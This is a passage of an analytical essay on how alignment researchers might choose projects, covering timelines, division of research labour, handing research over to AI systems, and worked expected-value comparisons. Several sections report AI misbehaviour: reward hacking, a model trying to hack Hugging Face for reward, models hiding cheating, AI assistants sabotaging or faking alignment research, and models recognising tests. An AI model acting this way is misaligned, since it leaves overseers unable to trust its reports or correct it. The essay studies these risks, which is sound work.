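The choice also depends on how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is, so two people with the same forecast of when it will arrive may choose differently. If someone thinks disaster is unlikely overall, most of the disasters they do expect will probably be in worlds where AI came unusually soon and caught everyone unprepared, so their work can prevent the most harm in those worlds. Delaney compares this to firefighting. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may do best to work as though there is plenty of time, because the few worlds where people survive will tend to be those where they had it, and those are the worlds where the work can help. Soares reasons in a similar way. His median forecast puts AGI less than decades away, but when he assumes that things go well, he expects that there was more time.

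This reasoning helps to explain why some of the people most worried about AI work on the slowest research, but it is risky because it lets researchers ignore the early dates they think most probable. They still have to multiply a project's better odds if AI arrives late by the chance that it does. If a project has a 10% chance of making the difference when AI arrives after 2040, and the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of AI arriving that late, the project has a 2% chance overall. A modest component with a 3% chance of making the difference in the other 80% of cases has a 2.4% chance overall.

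Delaney finds the arguments for shorter timelines somewhat stronger and suggests planning around the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's forecasts put that date before the end of the decade, which leaves time for work on one component and perhaps for some early theory. He calls the rule very simplistic and would in principle weigh every date. He also thinks people with identical forecasts should specialise in different timelines, with staff at AI companies planning for very short ones and people still at school planning for longer ones.

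## How to count the work that other researchers and AI systems will do

The best project for one researcher depends on what others are doing. Two people can agree about which approach to alignment is most promising and still do more good by working on different ones, because the first few people on a neglected approach often add more than the three-hundredth person on a popular one. AI systems make it harder to estimate how much work others will do, since they may do much of the research before anyone needs the results.

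### When the next researcher should take the worse approach

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set out the standard argument for dividing scientists among methods in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In it, scientists choose between methods for solving the same problem. Each scientist who joins a method raises its chance of success, but by less than the last one did. The community then usually does best by splitting up, even if everyone agrees that one method is better.

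Here is the argument with made-up numbers. Ten researchers can use method A, which would succeed 60% of the time with unlimited staff, or method B, which would succeed 30% of the time. With n people on A and m on B,

P(A) = 0.6 × n/(n + 2) and P(B) = 0.3 × m/(m + 2).

The methods succeed or fail independently, and the community needs only one of them to work.

| People on A | People on B | P(A) | P(B) | At least one works |
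|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 47% | 18% | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 43% | 21% | 55% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

If three people move from A to B, A loses about three percentage points and B gains 18. If all ten are on A, an eleventh person would add 0.8 points by joining them and 5 points by starting on B, even if she agrees that A is twice as promising.

Kitcher also asked whether scientists would divide up this way by themselves. If each one picks the method most likely to work, all ten pick A. They divide up better if each wants credit for success. Suppose each successful method earns a fixed amount of credit, which its users share equally. With ten people on A, each can expect 5% of that amount, while the first to switch to B can expect 10%. People keep switching until seven or eight remain on A, and the community's chance of success is then within half a percentage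 point of the best possible.

Alignment research probably doesn't correct itself this way. The correction happens only if credit depends on whether a method works, but alignment researchers earn credit for papers and useful tools long before anyone learns whether their methods work on superhuman systems. Newcomers can therefore keep earning credit for work on an approach that is already crowded.

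The best split also depends on how the approaches fail. If B can work only where A can't, their chances of success add up, and the best split moves to six and four, with a 65% chance of success. If whatever makes A fail would also make B fail, B adds much less. If the problem needs both A and B, the community should maximise P(A) × P(B), which in this example means five people on each. Kitcher's argument also assumes that one person can make a start, which isn't true of an agenda that produces nothing until it has five people.

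### Why researchers choose questions that are too narrow

Kitcher's scientists choose between methods for a given problem. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models a researcher who also chooses the question, including how far it lies from anything already known.

In the model, all questions lie on a line and their answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random walk, so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Outside the region people have explored, the variance of a guess equals the distance to the nearest known answer. Between two known answers a distance d apart, the variance at distance s from one of them is s(d − s)/d. Society acts on a guess only if its variance is below a limit q, and otherwise takes an alternative worth nothing. Acting on a guess with variance σ² is worth 1 − σ²/q.

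Take q = 1. Adding up the value of all the questions in the new gap, a discovery at distance d beyond the frontier is worth

d − d²/6, for d up to 4.

The value is largest at d = 3, where it equals 1.5. A discovery too close to existing knowledge adds little people couldn't have guessed. One too far away leaves a gap in which every guess is poor, and the value falls to about 1.15 at d = 6.

Searching for an answer takes effort, and it takes more when the researcher's initial guess is worse. She therefore chooses a question closer to existing knowledge than the one with the greatest immediate value. Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers choose questions that are too narrow and too often fail to answer them. They also cite an analysis of biomedical chemistry that found conservative research strategies were more common than risky ones.

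Their remedy is an occasional "moonshot", a question further away than the immediate benefits justify. The formulas above show why it can pay.

| | Two steps outward | Moonshot first |
|---|---|---|
| First discovery | At 3, worth 1.5 | At 6, worth 1.15 |
| Variance facing the first researcher | 3 | 6 |
| Second discovery | At 6, worth 1.5 | At 3, worth 1.85 |
| Variance facing the second researcher | 3 | 1.5 |

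Both routes end with the same knowledge, worth 3 in total. But after a moonshot, the second researcher faces a more valuable question with half the uncertainty, so she is more likely to attempt it and to succeed. The first researcher's search is harder, however, and the initial benefit is smaller. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that a funder should encourage moonshots if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

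Some of this fits alignment well. Findings about one AI model help people guess about similar ones, and a good distant result could give many people something to fill in. With a definition of deception that held for any kind of mind, for example, interpretability researchers would know what to look for. The theoretical model also explains narrow choices without assuming vanity or bad incentives. Its researcher gets a reward proportional to the immediate benefit to society, but she still aims too near because she bears the cost and gains nothing from what later researchers build.

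Other assumptions fit badly:

- Society can always decline to act on a poor guess, at no cost. A careful AI developer can't stop a careless one from acting.
- A discovery is a correct answer that everyone recognises. A theory of alignment may be wrong without anyone knowing.
- All questions matter equally, whereas in a conjunctive problem one unanswered question can spoil the rest.
- The path has no jumps. Soares's sharp left turn would be a jump, and results on either side of it might say little about the other.

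Patience is the biggest difficulty. If dangerous systems arrive before anyone has filled the gap, the moonshot was simply a worse first project. So the model gives a funder with a few years to spare a reason to pay for some distant work, and it gives a funder who expects two years much less reason, unless something can fill the gap quickly. (AI systems might.)

### The dispute over how many people work on alignment

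Both arguments require somebody to know who is working on what. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that almost nobody works on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent systems. Their list has groups on it and no headcount:

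- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research bet by Christiano;
- "probably" Sequent, which had announced itself the day before;
- parts of Google DeepMind, for work on agent foundations and some of its work on debate;
- scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley.

A final entry consists of two question marks.

*PSA* counts only work that is unarguably a direct attempt to make superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. It classes most other AI safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations, and control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). It allows that research on understanding misalignment might partly count, and that making current models behave well might help with more ambitious alignment. Nguyen and Barnett, who don't work on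 alignment themselves, didn't call this distribution of effort a mistake. They soon decided their title was needlessly provocative and narrowed it to "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

The earlier post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had already warned that people who see constant talk about AI risk wrongly infer that many researchers are working on alignment.

The most detailed reply, very probably by Christiano, estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The thread circulates without names, but the writer of a follow-up comment quotes a 2016 passage as their own, and Christiano claims the same passage in *Returning to ARC* (2026), the essay announcing that he would lead ARC again. The reply and the essay also contain closely matching views about which work is underrated.

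In the reply, the author counts research on supervising difficult tasks, on how honesty and cheating generalise, on interpretability, and on testing models for bad behaviour. He concedes that far more money and effort has gone into incremental improvements than into indefinitely scalable methods. Many people now want to align slightly superhuman systems and work out the rest as they go. He knows the standard arguments that such work is irrelevant to superhuman AI and finds them unpersuasive. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. But he also thinks machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists predictably underrate foundational work, because there is a real chance that the other methods will fail.

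Other commenters objected to the criterion. One asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative way of explaining networks should count when interpretability research that builds on current methods doesn't. Another pointed out that debate isn't indefinitely scalable and wouldn't be enough by itself, and asked whether "alignment" meant an indefinitely scalable method or only one for the earliest superintelligences.

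Another commenter guessed at the criterion's rationale, but only half accepted it. What works on today's models may tell people little about superintelligence, and anyone who sets out to align today's models will drift towards methods that work because the models are weak. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a project, but it doesn't justify giving a whole category of projects a value of zero, and *PSA* doesn't do that.

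### Which count to use

A researcher choosing what to work on needs to know how many people are doing work that would still help if the popular methods failed, and neither of these numbers measures that.

Christiano sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. *Returning to ARC* sorts most current research into three groups: influencing how models generalise from their training, stopping misaligned models from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He thinks the projects within each of the first two groups are highly correlated. Very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details, in which case every project in the first group would fail. Monitoring and control, which belong to the second group, may all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when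 somebody points it out. Detection would still work, but it wouldn't provide a way to fix the misalignment.

So in the bad quarter of cases, the few hundred direct researchers may shrink to a small number. Suppose 300 people work on methods that matter in the other 75% of cases, and 20 on methods that matter in the bad 25%. If the value of each line of work grows with the logarithm of its staff, one more person adds an amount proportional to probability divided by headcount:

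0.75/300 = 0.0025 and 0.25/20 = 0.0125.

The newcomer does five times as much good on the neglected side if the two lines are equally tractable and equally important where they apply. If the neglected problem is five times as hard to make progress on, she should be indifferent between them. The figure of 20 is invented, since *PSA* gives no headcount, but the calculation shows that people in this argument should be debating how tractable and important each problem is, as well as how few people work on it.

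Christiano's choice is consistent with this reasoning. He thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, but he has chosen to lead ARC, which does something else. ARC hopes to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training objective from those predictions. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

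He thinks very few other options compete with that. He is recruiting for his own organisation, and nobody can check his figures. But they are modest, and a reader can disagree with a particular number. Someone who puts ARC's chance at 1% should probably conclude that its work is worth roughly a tenth as much, apart from the smaller benefits, and look for a better unpopular project.

Foundational work may also become more neglected as AI improves. In the *PSA* thread, one commenter said theoretical alignment was in a slump because its researchers had expected AI to need deep insights into intelligence, but developers had made progress through data, computing power and trial and error. Christiano replied that ARC's theory is meant for exactly the kind of models developers now build. He thought incremental work naturally looks more exciting over time, as the problems of real systems become more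 like the long-run worries. If so, researchers will keep moving towards incremental work even if the case for foundational work hasn't changed.

The commenters then argued about whether theory ever leads experiment. One held that practically every major science since the eighteenth century grew by trial and error informed by a narrow understanding. Others replied that Einstein derived general relativity largely from principles, and also cited the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. One proposed a useful test, which was to ask whether people could still have built a technology if experiments had been arbitrarily expensive. He thought they could have built both the bomb and the aircraft at perhaps ten to a hundred times the cost, but neither without theory. His opponent answered that bomb designers needed measurements they could not have calculated, and that the first experimental reactors came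 before a developed theory of reactors.

Although the history is inconclusive, the test also applies to alignment. Experiments on current models are cheap to run, but researchers may not get to repeat an experiment on a system that could escape human control. Theory is therefore more valuable for such systems, even if its record elsewhere is poor.

### Leaving the rest to AI systems

All these counts leave out the AI systems that may soon do alignment research. If a handover to them works, people only have to align the first system good enough to continue the research. That system then helps to align its successor, and so on, as in a proof by induction.

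In *leogao's Shortform*, the alignment researcher leogao claims that the base case may be nearly done. If the first system to take over alignment research is about as aligned as current models, people already have a very similar system to study, and ordinary work on today's models is direct progress on the base case. He grants that models sometimes lie or flatter, but he finds it very unlikely that GPT-5 is pretending to be aligned so it can sabotage alignment research later.

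This favours intermediate problems, such as getting honest and careful research out of systems somewhat more capable than people, or checking research that no human could have produced. A researcher would leave methods for arbitrarily capable systems to her successors. She also wouldn't work on making a chatbot more polite, unless the same technique made it a more trustworthy researcher.

*Returning to ARC* makes the base case look less secure. Christiano writes that modern systems are not aligned with human intent, and that evidence from the last few years has made it look more likely that a model penalised for cheating will try harder not to get caught. He cites a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. He sees no interesting conceptual difference between that and a more capable model trying to take over a government for the same reason.

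These positions are closer than they seem. A model that cheats for short-term reward isn't plotting against its successors' alignment, so leogao could be right that GPT-5 has no long-term plan. But a research assistant that tries to make its work *look* successful is a bad choice to run alignment research, where nobody can easily tell success from failure. When deciding whether to hand over the research, this misalignment may matter as much as plotting.

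### Unfinished agendas as a starting point

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) defends the opposite choice, also based on the prospect of a handover. The post concedes that agent foundations may be decades from practical use if people do all the work. But AI systems that arrive sooner could continue it, and people who already understand a line of research can direct AI systems towards it much better. Without half-finished agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgment about what to study. The post therefore recommends making as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before the handover. Interpretability and control need this defence less, because they may be useful in the short term.

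By this argument, a theory can be useful before it is finished. In the previous section, a theory that becomes usable in 2037 lost most of its value on short timelines. If AI systems can complete it in 2030, its value depends on how good a starting point it is by then. A clear statement of the problem, with a record of which approaches fail and why, could be worth more than a partial proof that only its author understands.

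One commenter objected that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy work. The same commenter worried that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe the argument. The factor of ten is a guess, but if it is about right, the argument justifies only projects that were far more useful than the alternatives before that reduction.

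One commenter pointed out that AI systems will pursue an agenda only if the people who control them, or the systems themselves, choose it. If the leading companies don't take a theorist's work seriously, it may never be used. On this view, part of the research is earning credibility and reaching a widely accepted account of how the work would help.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that several companies have plenty of computing power, and if even one sells access to a strong model, outsiders can use it on any agenda they like. They would need skill at using AIs as researchers. Others replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, and might restrict their best models once these became too dangerous or too profitable to share. If progress had sped up, a rival 90 days behind could also be far behind in ability. The outsider's case therefore depends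 on continued access to models near the frontier, which a theorist can't control but can try to arrange in advance.

Planning for a handover also changes the order of tasks. One commenter would postpone projects that mostly need engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Another thought it most important to have ready a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work at all. That fits Steinhardt's advice to start with the tests most likely to show that a plan will fail. In addition, a test that people can't yet carry out may still be worth designing so that an AI system can run it.

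### How a handover can fail

Carlsmith's main worries about automating alignment research are that people may be unable to tell good research from bad, that the AI systems may deliberately sabotage the research, and that developers may give it too little time or effort.

Evaluation is the most basic of these, because a system that has merely learned to please its reviewers can mislead them. Reviewers can repeat an experiment that has a clear result, but they may have only their own judgment to assess an argument that some method will still work on a much more capable system. Christiano expects that strategic and conceptual work by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. People may also be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has identified a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

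Sabotage makes this worse, because a system trying to mislead its reviewers will put errors where they are least likely to look. Having AI systems check each other also helps less if they had similar training and share the same aims. Handing the work over to a system like that could be worse than not handing it over, because people would check its work less carefully.

Christiano doubts that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by as much as four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He expects the period in which AI systems can help to be chaotic, with the systems speeding everything up but not yet able to replace people. Human attention will be scarce, and much of it will go to immediate threats. Even very capable systems will have trouble splitting some research into parallel tasks, and people may not understand a solution in an unfamiliar area quickly enough to trust it. He concludes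 that later help will matter a great deal but won't make preparation now irrelevant.

Christiano isn't convinced by the usual argument for waiting until the problem is clearer, because he described the likely form of advanced AI in 2016 and thinks the description holds up well in 2026. He suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did in the last ten years.

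The benefit of waiting for details is also limited. Suppose the right method depends entirely on how developers end up building advanced AI, and the likeliest design has probability p. Someone who works on that design today has a chance p of being right, so knowing the design would make her effort at most 1/p times as valuable. If p is one half, waiting at best doubles its value. For early work to be worth less than a tenth of later work for this reason alone, every design would have to be less than 10% likely. Ord's similar figure also reflected other reasons to wait. This limit weakens the case for waiting but doesn't remove it, because it doesn't cover the benefit of better tools, and AI assistants could be much better tools.

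### Which pieces AI systems can take first

How much of a project AI systems can take over seems to depend more on whether someone can check each step than on how ambitious the project is. ARC's goal is about as ambitious as any in the field, but much of its daily work is mathematical, and Christiano says language models can increasingly automate it. He is hiring someone to speed this up. So a research programme on the whole problem can contain many well-specified pieces, while a modest-sounding project, such as deciding whether an assistant's policy advice is honest, may contain hardly any.

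*Alignment is not solved*, an essay about progress on Anthropic's models, describes the same division. In tests, "agentic misalignment", a kind of harmful behaviour by models acting on their own, fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. But developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. They rely on that ability to make training data, review transcripts and judge whether anything has improved. On tasks where they can't understand the output, they would be improving a score that they could neither inspect nor fully trust. The essay reports little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, which lack clear right answers.

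The low score is good evidence that developers can remove a failure they know how to measure. It's weak evidence about failures they haven't thought to test for, and even weaker evidence about models that recognise the tests.

The same division suggests that capabilities research will speed up before the harder parts of alignment. An AI system can try thousands of changes to make a model learn faster and measure whether each one helped, but there is no such measure of whether a method would survive superhuman deception. Suppose that without AI assistance, people expect dangerous systems in five years and need four to finish the alignment work. If AI assistance makes capabilities research five times as fast and the alignment work twice as fast, the systems arrive in one year and the alignment work takes two. The alignment work then finishes a year after the systems arrive instead of a year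 before, even though it takes half as long.

For someone choosing a project now, this is a reason to sort the steps of a plan by how they can be checked. Steps with a reliable automatic check, such as a formal proof or a repeatable experiment, are better left to AI systems, unless people need the result before those systems are ready. Steps that only an experienced person can judge are worth more human time now. The most valuable steps may be those that make such judgements automatically checkable, for instance by replacing "find out whether this model is honest" with a prediction about its behaviour that an experiment could contradict.

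## A worked comparison of three projects

Suppose five researchers who want to work together are choosing among three projects. The first would try to solve the whole alignment problem. The second would try to ensure that AI systems slightly more capable than people can be trusted to do alignment research. The third would finish one piece of the problem, such as a reliable test for whether a current model is hiding something. The team thinks transformative AI could arrive in 2, 5 or 20 years, and only results that come before then count.

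All the inputs are made up. Nobody knows how much work any of these projects needs, and different numbers can reverse the answer, as several below do. The calculation is useful mainly for finding which guesses the choice depends on.

### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a simple model of this kind of ignorance in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it, and any smaller effort achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, even to within a factor of ten, so the model gives equal probability to every doubling of effort between the smallest plausible amount, x, and the largest, y. Within that range, going from 20 to 40 researcher-years is as likely to bring the solution as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

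In other words, D is log-uniform: its logarithm is spread evenly between ln x and ln y, a range of length ln(y/x). A team that has put in effort z has covered the stretch from ln x to ln z, which has length ln(z/x). Its chance of success is the fraction it has covered:

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), for z between x and y.

The chance of success is 0 with less than x years of work and 1 with more than y. Between x and y, each doubling of the work adds ln 2/ln(y/x) to the chance. After z years, one more year adds about 1/(z ln(y/x)), so the hundredth year adds much less than the thirtieth. If the team has worked for z years and has not succeeded, it can rule out every difficulty below z, and its chance of succeeding in the next year is about 1/(z ln(y/z)).

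Using a single best guess instead of the full range would give very different answers. If the whole problem takes between 20 and 20,000 researcher-years, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 630. Someone who planned on 630 would conclude that a team with 100 researcher-years had no chance of solving the problem, but its chance under the model is 23%.

The model suits one-time problems that don't resemble a class of tasks of known difficulty. Cotton-Barratt suggests using it when no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability, though he allows a looser limit. All three projects exceed 30%, since a tenfold range holds 33% of the probability for the whole problem, 38% for the middle project and 50% for the piece. A team that knows this much about the piece might do better to look up how long similar tools took to build.

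The formula needs changing, or replacing, in several situations:

- Part of the job is routine work of known size. No effort below that size can succeed, and the probability may bunch just above it.
- People already know a slow method that works. The probability then has a spike at that method's cost.
- Every hour of work pays off separately, as in clearing a heap of rubbish.
- The team wouldn't recognise a solution if it had one, so it can't learn from the lack of success.
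- The problem may be impossible. The team should then multiply P(z) by the chance that a solution exists.

The evidence for equal odds per doubling is thin. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures were proved at a steady rate, half of them within about 100 years. Since the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, this is close to what the model predicts. But AI Impacts warns of biases in the data, and a conjecture that somebody proves within a month may never become notable. A common theoretical argument is that people solve the easiest problems first, but *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that this largely assumes the conclusion.

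Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* makes a better argument, which covers whole fields. It shows that a field with many unrelated problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, should get roughly equal benefits from each doubling of its resources. This holds whether people pick the best problems first or work on all of them at once, but it can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The result also requires that no single discovery be much more valuable than the next. If one is, Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model, perhaps combined with the many-problem model. This applies to alignment if a full solution is worth far more than anything else in the field.

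### The calculation

Value is relative to a complete solution, which counts as 1.

| Project | Least effort, x | Greatest effort, y | ln(y/x) | Value of success, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 20 | 20,000 | 6.908 | 1 |
| Middle project | 5 | 2,000 | 5.991 | 0.2 |
| One piece | 2 | 200 | 4.605 | 0.05 |

Five people put in 10 researcher-years in 2 years, 25 in 5 years and 100 in 20 years.

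| Project | Effort, z | ln(z/x) | Divided by ln(y/x) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 10 | below x | – | 0 |
| Whole problem | 25 | 0.223 | 0.223/6.908 | 0.032 |
| Whole problem | 100 | 1.609 | 1.609/6.908 | 0.233 |
| Middle project | 10 | 0.693 | 0.693/5.991 | 0.116 |
| Middle project | 25 | 1.609 | 1.609/5.991 | 0.269 |
| Middle project | 100 | 2.996 | 2.996/5.991 | 0.500 |
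| One piece | 10 | 1.609 | 1.609/4.605 | 0.349 |
| One piece | 25 | 2.526 | 2.526/4.605 | 0.548 |
| One piece | 100 | 3.912 | 3.912/4.605 | 0.849 |

The team now weights the three dates at 0.4 for 2 years, 0.4 for 5 years and 0.2 for 20 years in a slower forecast, and at 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 in a faster one. The weights can include leverage as well as probability. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

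| Forecast and project | Weighted chance of success | Times v | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, whole problem | 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.032 + 0.2 × 0.233 | × 1 | 0.060 |
| Slower, middle project | 0.4 × 0.116 + 0.4 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.500 | × 0.2 | 0.051 |
| Slower, one piece | 0.4 × 0.349 + 0.4 × 0.548 + 0.2 × 0.849 | × 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Faster, whole problem | 0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.032 + 0.05 × 0.233 | × 1 | 0.020 |
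| Faster, middle project | 0.7 × 0.116 + 0.25 × 0.269 + 0.05 × 0.500 | × 0.2 | 0.035 |
| Faster, one piece | 0.7 × 0.349 + 0.25 × 0.548 + 0.05 × 0.849 | × 0.05 | 0.021 |

Working on the whole problem has the highest expected value under the slower forecast, but only narrowly, while the middle project is clearly ahead under the faster one. Even under the slower forecast, the team working on the whole problem has only about a 6% chance of solving it. Nearly four fifths of that project's expected value comes from the 20-year case, which has a weight of only 0.2.

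### Serial years and AI labour

Suppose the whole problem also needs ten years of steps that must be done in order. The team then can't finish by the 5-year date, so only the project's 20-year term counts. On the slower forecast, that term is 0.2 × 0.233 = 0.047, slightly less than the middle project's 0.051.

Now suppose AI systems multiply the team's effort by ten. The three dates then bring 100, 250 and 1,000 researcher-years' worth of work.

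| Assumptions | Whole | Middle | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower forecast | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Slower, and the whole needs ten serial years | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Faster forecast | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Faster, with tenfold effort | 0.283 | 0.111 | 0.045 |
| Faster, with tenfold effort and ten serial years for the whole | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.045 |

Extra effort helps the whole problem most. While the team is inside a project's range, doubling its effort is worth v × ln 2/ln(y/x), which is 0.100 for the whole problem, 0.023 for the middle project and 0.008 for the piece. Extra effort also soon stops helping the piece, since 200 researcher-years are certain to finish it. On the faster forecast, slightly more than doubling everyone's effort is enough to put the whole problem ahead. Hiring six more people would have the same effect as AI assistance of that size, provided eleven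 people could work together as well as five.

The tenfold case favours the whole problem because it assumes that AI assistance is available from the first day and speeds up every project equally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that judging whether the next generation of AI systems is safe involves vague tasks that people find hard to check, and whole-problem work may contain more of them. If AI assistance multiplies effort on the middle project by ten, it has to multiply effort on the whole problem by at least three for the whole problem to be as valuable. If the ten years of serial work can't be shortened, the extra labour comes too late at two of the three dates, and the middle project is about four times as valuable as the whole problem.

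### What a partial success is worth

Of the inputs, researchers probably disagree most about the value of a partial success. On the slower forecast, the middle project comes first if its success is worth more than 0.235 of a complete solution, instead of the assumed 0.2. On the faster forecast, it comes first unless its success is worth less than 0.122, in which case the piece narrowly beats it. The piece also comes first on the faster forecast if its own success is worth 0.082 instead of 0.05, and few people could say with confidence which of those two values is right for a deception test.

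One way to estimate v is to divide the amount the project would lower the risk of disaster by the amount a complete solution would lower it. Two researchers might agree that success on the middle project would halve the odds of disaster, and that a complete solution would remove the risk. If the first researcher starts from a 20% risk, halving the odds lowers it to about 11.1%. That is a drop of 8.9 percentage points out of a possible 20, so v is about 0.44. If the second starts from 99%, halving the odds lowers the risk only to about 98%, so v is about 0.01.

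On the slower forecast, the middle project is worth 0.113 to the optimist and 0.0025 to the pessimist, and the whole problem is worth 0.060 to both. So the optimist should take the middle project and the pessimist should attempt the whole problem. They disagree only about how much danger remains after the research succeeds.

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a position close to the pessimist's. It answers no, because someone who knew what they were doing could design an AI system with some tolerance for error. But, much like Mayer, it predicts that a partly aligned system would lead to catastrophe, even if it behaved nicely 95% of the time. This argument is about partly aligned systems, not partly finished research, so a middle project that fully aligned a limited system could still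 have a high value if people used that system well.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, predicts that alignment will resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography. In those fields, people add layers of precautions and patch holes until the result is safe enough. If that is right, the problem is largely layered, and 0.05 for a solid piece could be too low. The essay also says that missing one very abstract idea might leave a hole that nobody can patch. The conjunctive view would then be closer to the truth.

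### How long the work might take

The bottom of each range deserves more care than it usually gets. The whole problem scores zero at the 2-year date because its range starts at 20 researcher-years and the team can supply 10. Lowering the start to 10 doesn't change that zero, but on the faster forecast it raises the project's value from 0.020 to 0.045, more than the middle project's. So the choice depends on whether a very lucky team could solve alignment in 10 researcher-years or would need 20. The sharp cutoff is a simplification, since Cotton-Barratt uses the flat range to roughly approximate a smooth curve, and the approximation is worst at the ends.

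Raising the whole problem's upper limit has a smaller effect. On the slower forecast, the whole problem stays ahead of the middle project until that limit reaches about 66,000 researcher-years. The chance that no solution exists affects its lead more. If the team puts that chance at 15%, the two projects are about level.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* offers a rough check on the upper limit, using estimates produced mostly by AI models:

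| Problem | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to and including the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, if people ever solve it | 6,000–60,000 |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay guesses that alignment is 10 to 20% done. Dividing the effort so far by those shares gives a total of between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, so the example's upper limit of 20,000 is near the optimistic end. One reader objected that a person-year now achieves more than one did in the nineteenth century. The writer replied that the 10% guess already allowed for this, since it rests mainly on the last five years of work.

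These figures also raise the awkward matter of work that other people have already done. Suppose the field has spent 10,000 person-years on the whole problem and the most it could need is 100,000. If nobody has solved it yet, five people working for 20 years add

ln(10,100/10,000) / ln(100,000/10,000) ≈ 0.004.

That is 0.4%, compared with 23% in the example. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* made the same correction to a spreadsheet that divided the field's chance of success equally among its members. An extra researcher adds less than the average one, so the commenter would spread the chance over doublings of total effort.

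The larger figure makes sense only if the five have an approach of their own that earlier researchers have barely tried. The correction applies to the other projects too. If 50 researcher-years have already gone into the piece without success, another 10 add 13%, compared with 35% for the first 10. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate count of past effort for each approach rather than one figure for the whole field.

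### What a failed attempt leaves behind

So far, a failed project has been worth nothing. In practice it may leave a useful tool, a clearer statement of the problem or, as with P versus NP, proof that some approaches can't work. If a failed attempt leaves behind something worth b, the expected value becomes

P × v + (1 − P) × b,

with P the weighted chance of success.

Attempts at the whole problem usually fail, so they benefit most from this credit. On the faster forecast, the whole problem overtakes the middle project if b is just 0.015, less than a third of the value of a finished piece, as long as failed attempts at the middle project leave nothing. Because so little credit can change the ranking, the argument "even if we fail, we'll learn a lot" is suspiciously powerful.

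Two checks weaken this argument. If every project leaves the same b when it fails, b has to reach 0.097 before the whole problem overtakes the middle project. That would make a failed attempt at the piece worth twice as much as the finished piece, which is not credible. By-products also take time. If a failed attempt at the whole problem leaves nothing useful after only 2 years, b has to be 0.053 at the later dates, which is about the value of a finished piece. The credit can be close to zero, as it was for Wentworth's failed image editor. A team that wants to claim credit for a by-product should name it beforehand and say who would use it.

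### Learning how hard alignment is before committing

The team could also study the difficulty of the whole problem before choosing. Suppose a perfectly reliable study would show whether the problem needs less than 200 researcher-years. In the model, that has a one in three chance of being true. If it is, ln(y/x) falls from 6.908 to 2.303, and the chances of success at the three dates rise to 0, 0.097 and 0.699. On the slower forecast, the whole problem is then worth 0.1786. If the problem needs more than 200, the team can't solve it by any of the dates, so it takes the middle project, worth 0.0507. The expected value with the study is therefore

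1/3 × 0.1786 + 2/3 × 0.0507 = 0.093.

Without the study, the best choice is worth 0.060, so the information adds 0.033 if the study takes no time. A real study would leave less time for the project that follows.

| Effort spent on the study | Slower forecast | Faster forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Free study | 0.093 | 0.043 |
| 1 researcher-year (about ten weeks for five people) | 0.089 | 0.039 |
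| 5 researcher-years (one year for five people) | 0.071 | 0.022 |

Under the slower forecast, even a year-long study of difficulty improves the result. Under the faster one, a ten-week study improves it, but a year-long study makes it much worse, because it uses up half the time in the 2-year case and leaves too little effort for the middle project to have any chance. So the argument for studying difficulty first is strong only when the study is quick or the team expects to have time.

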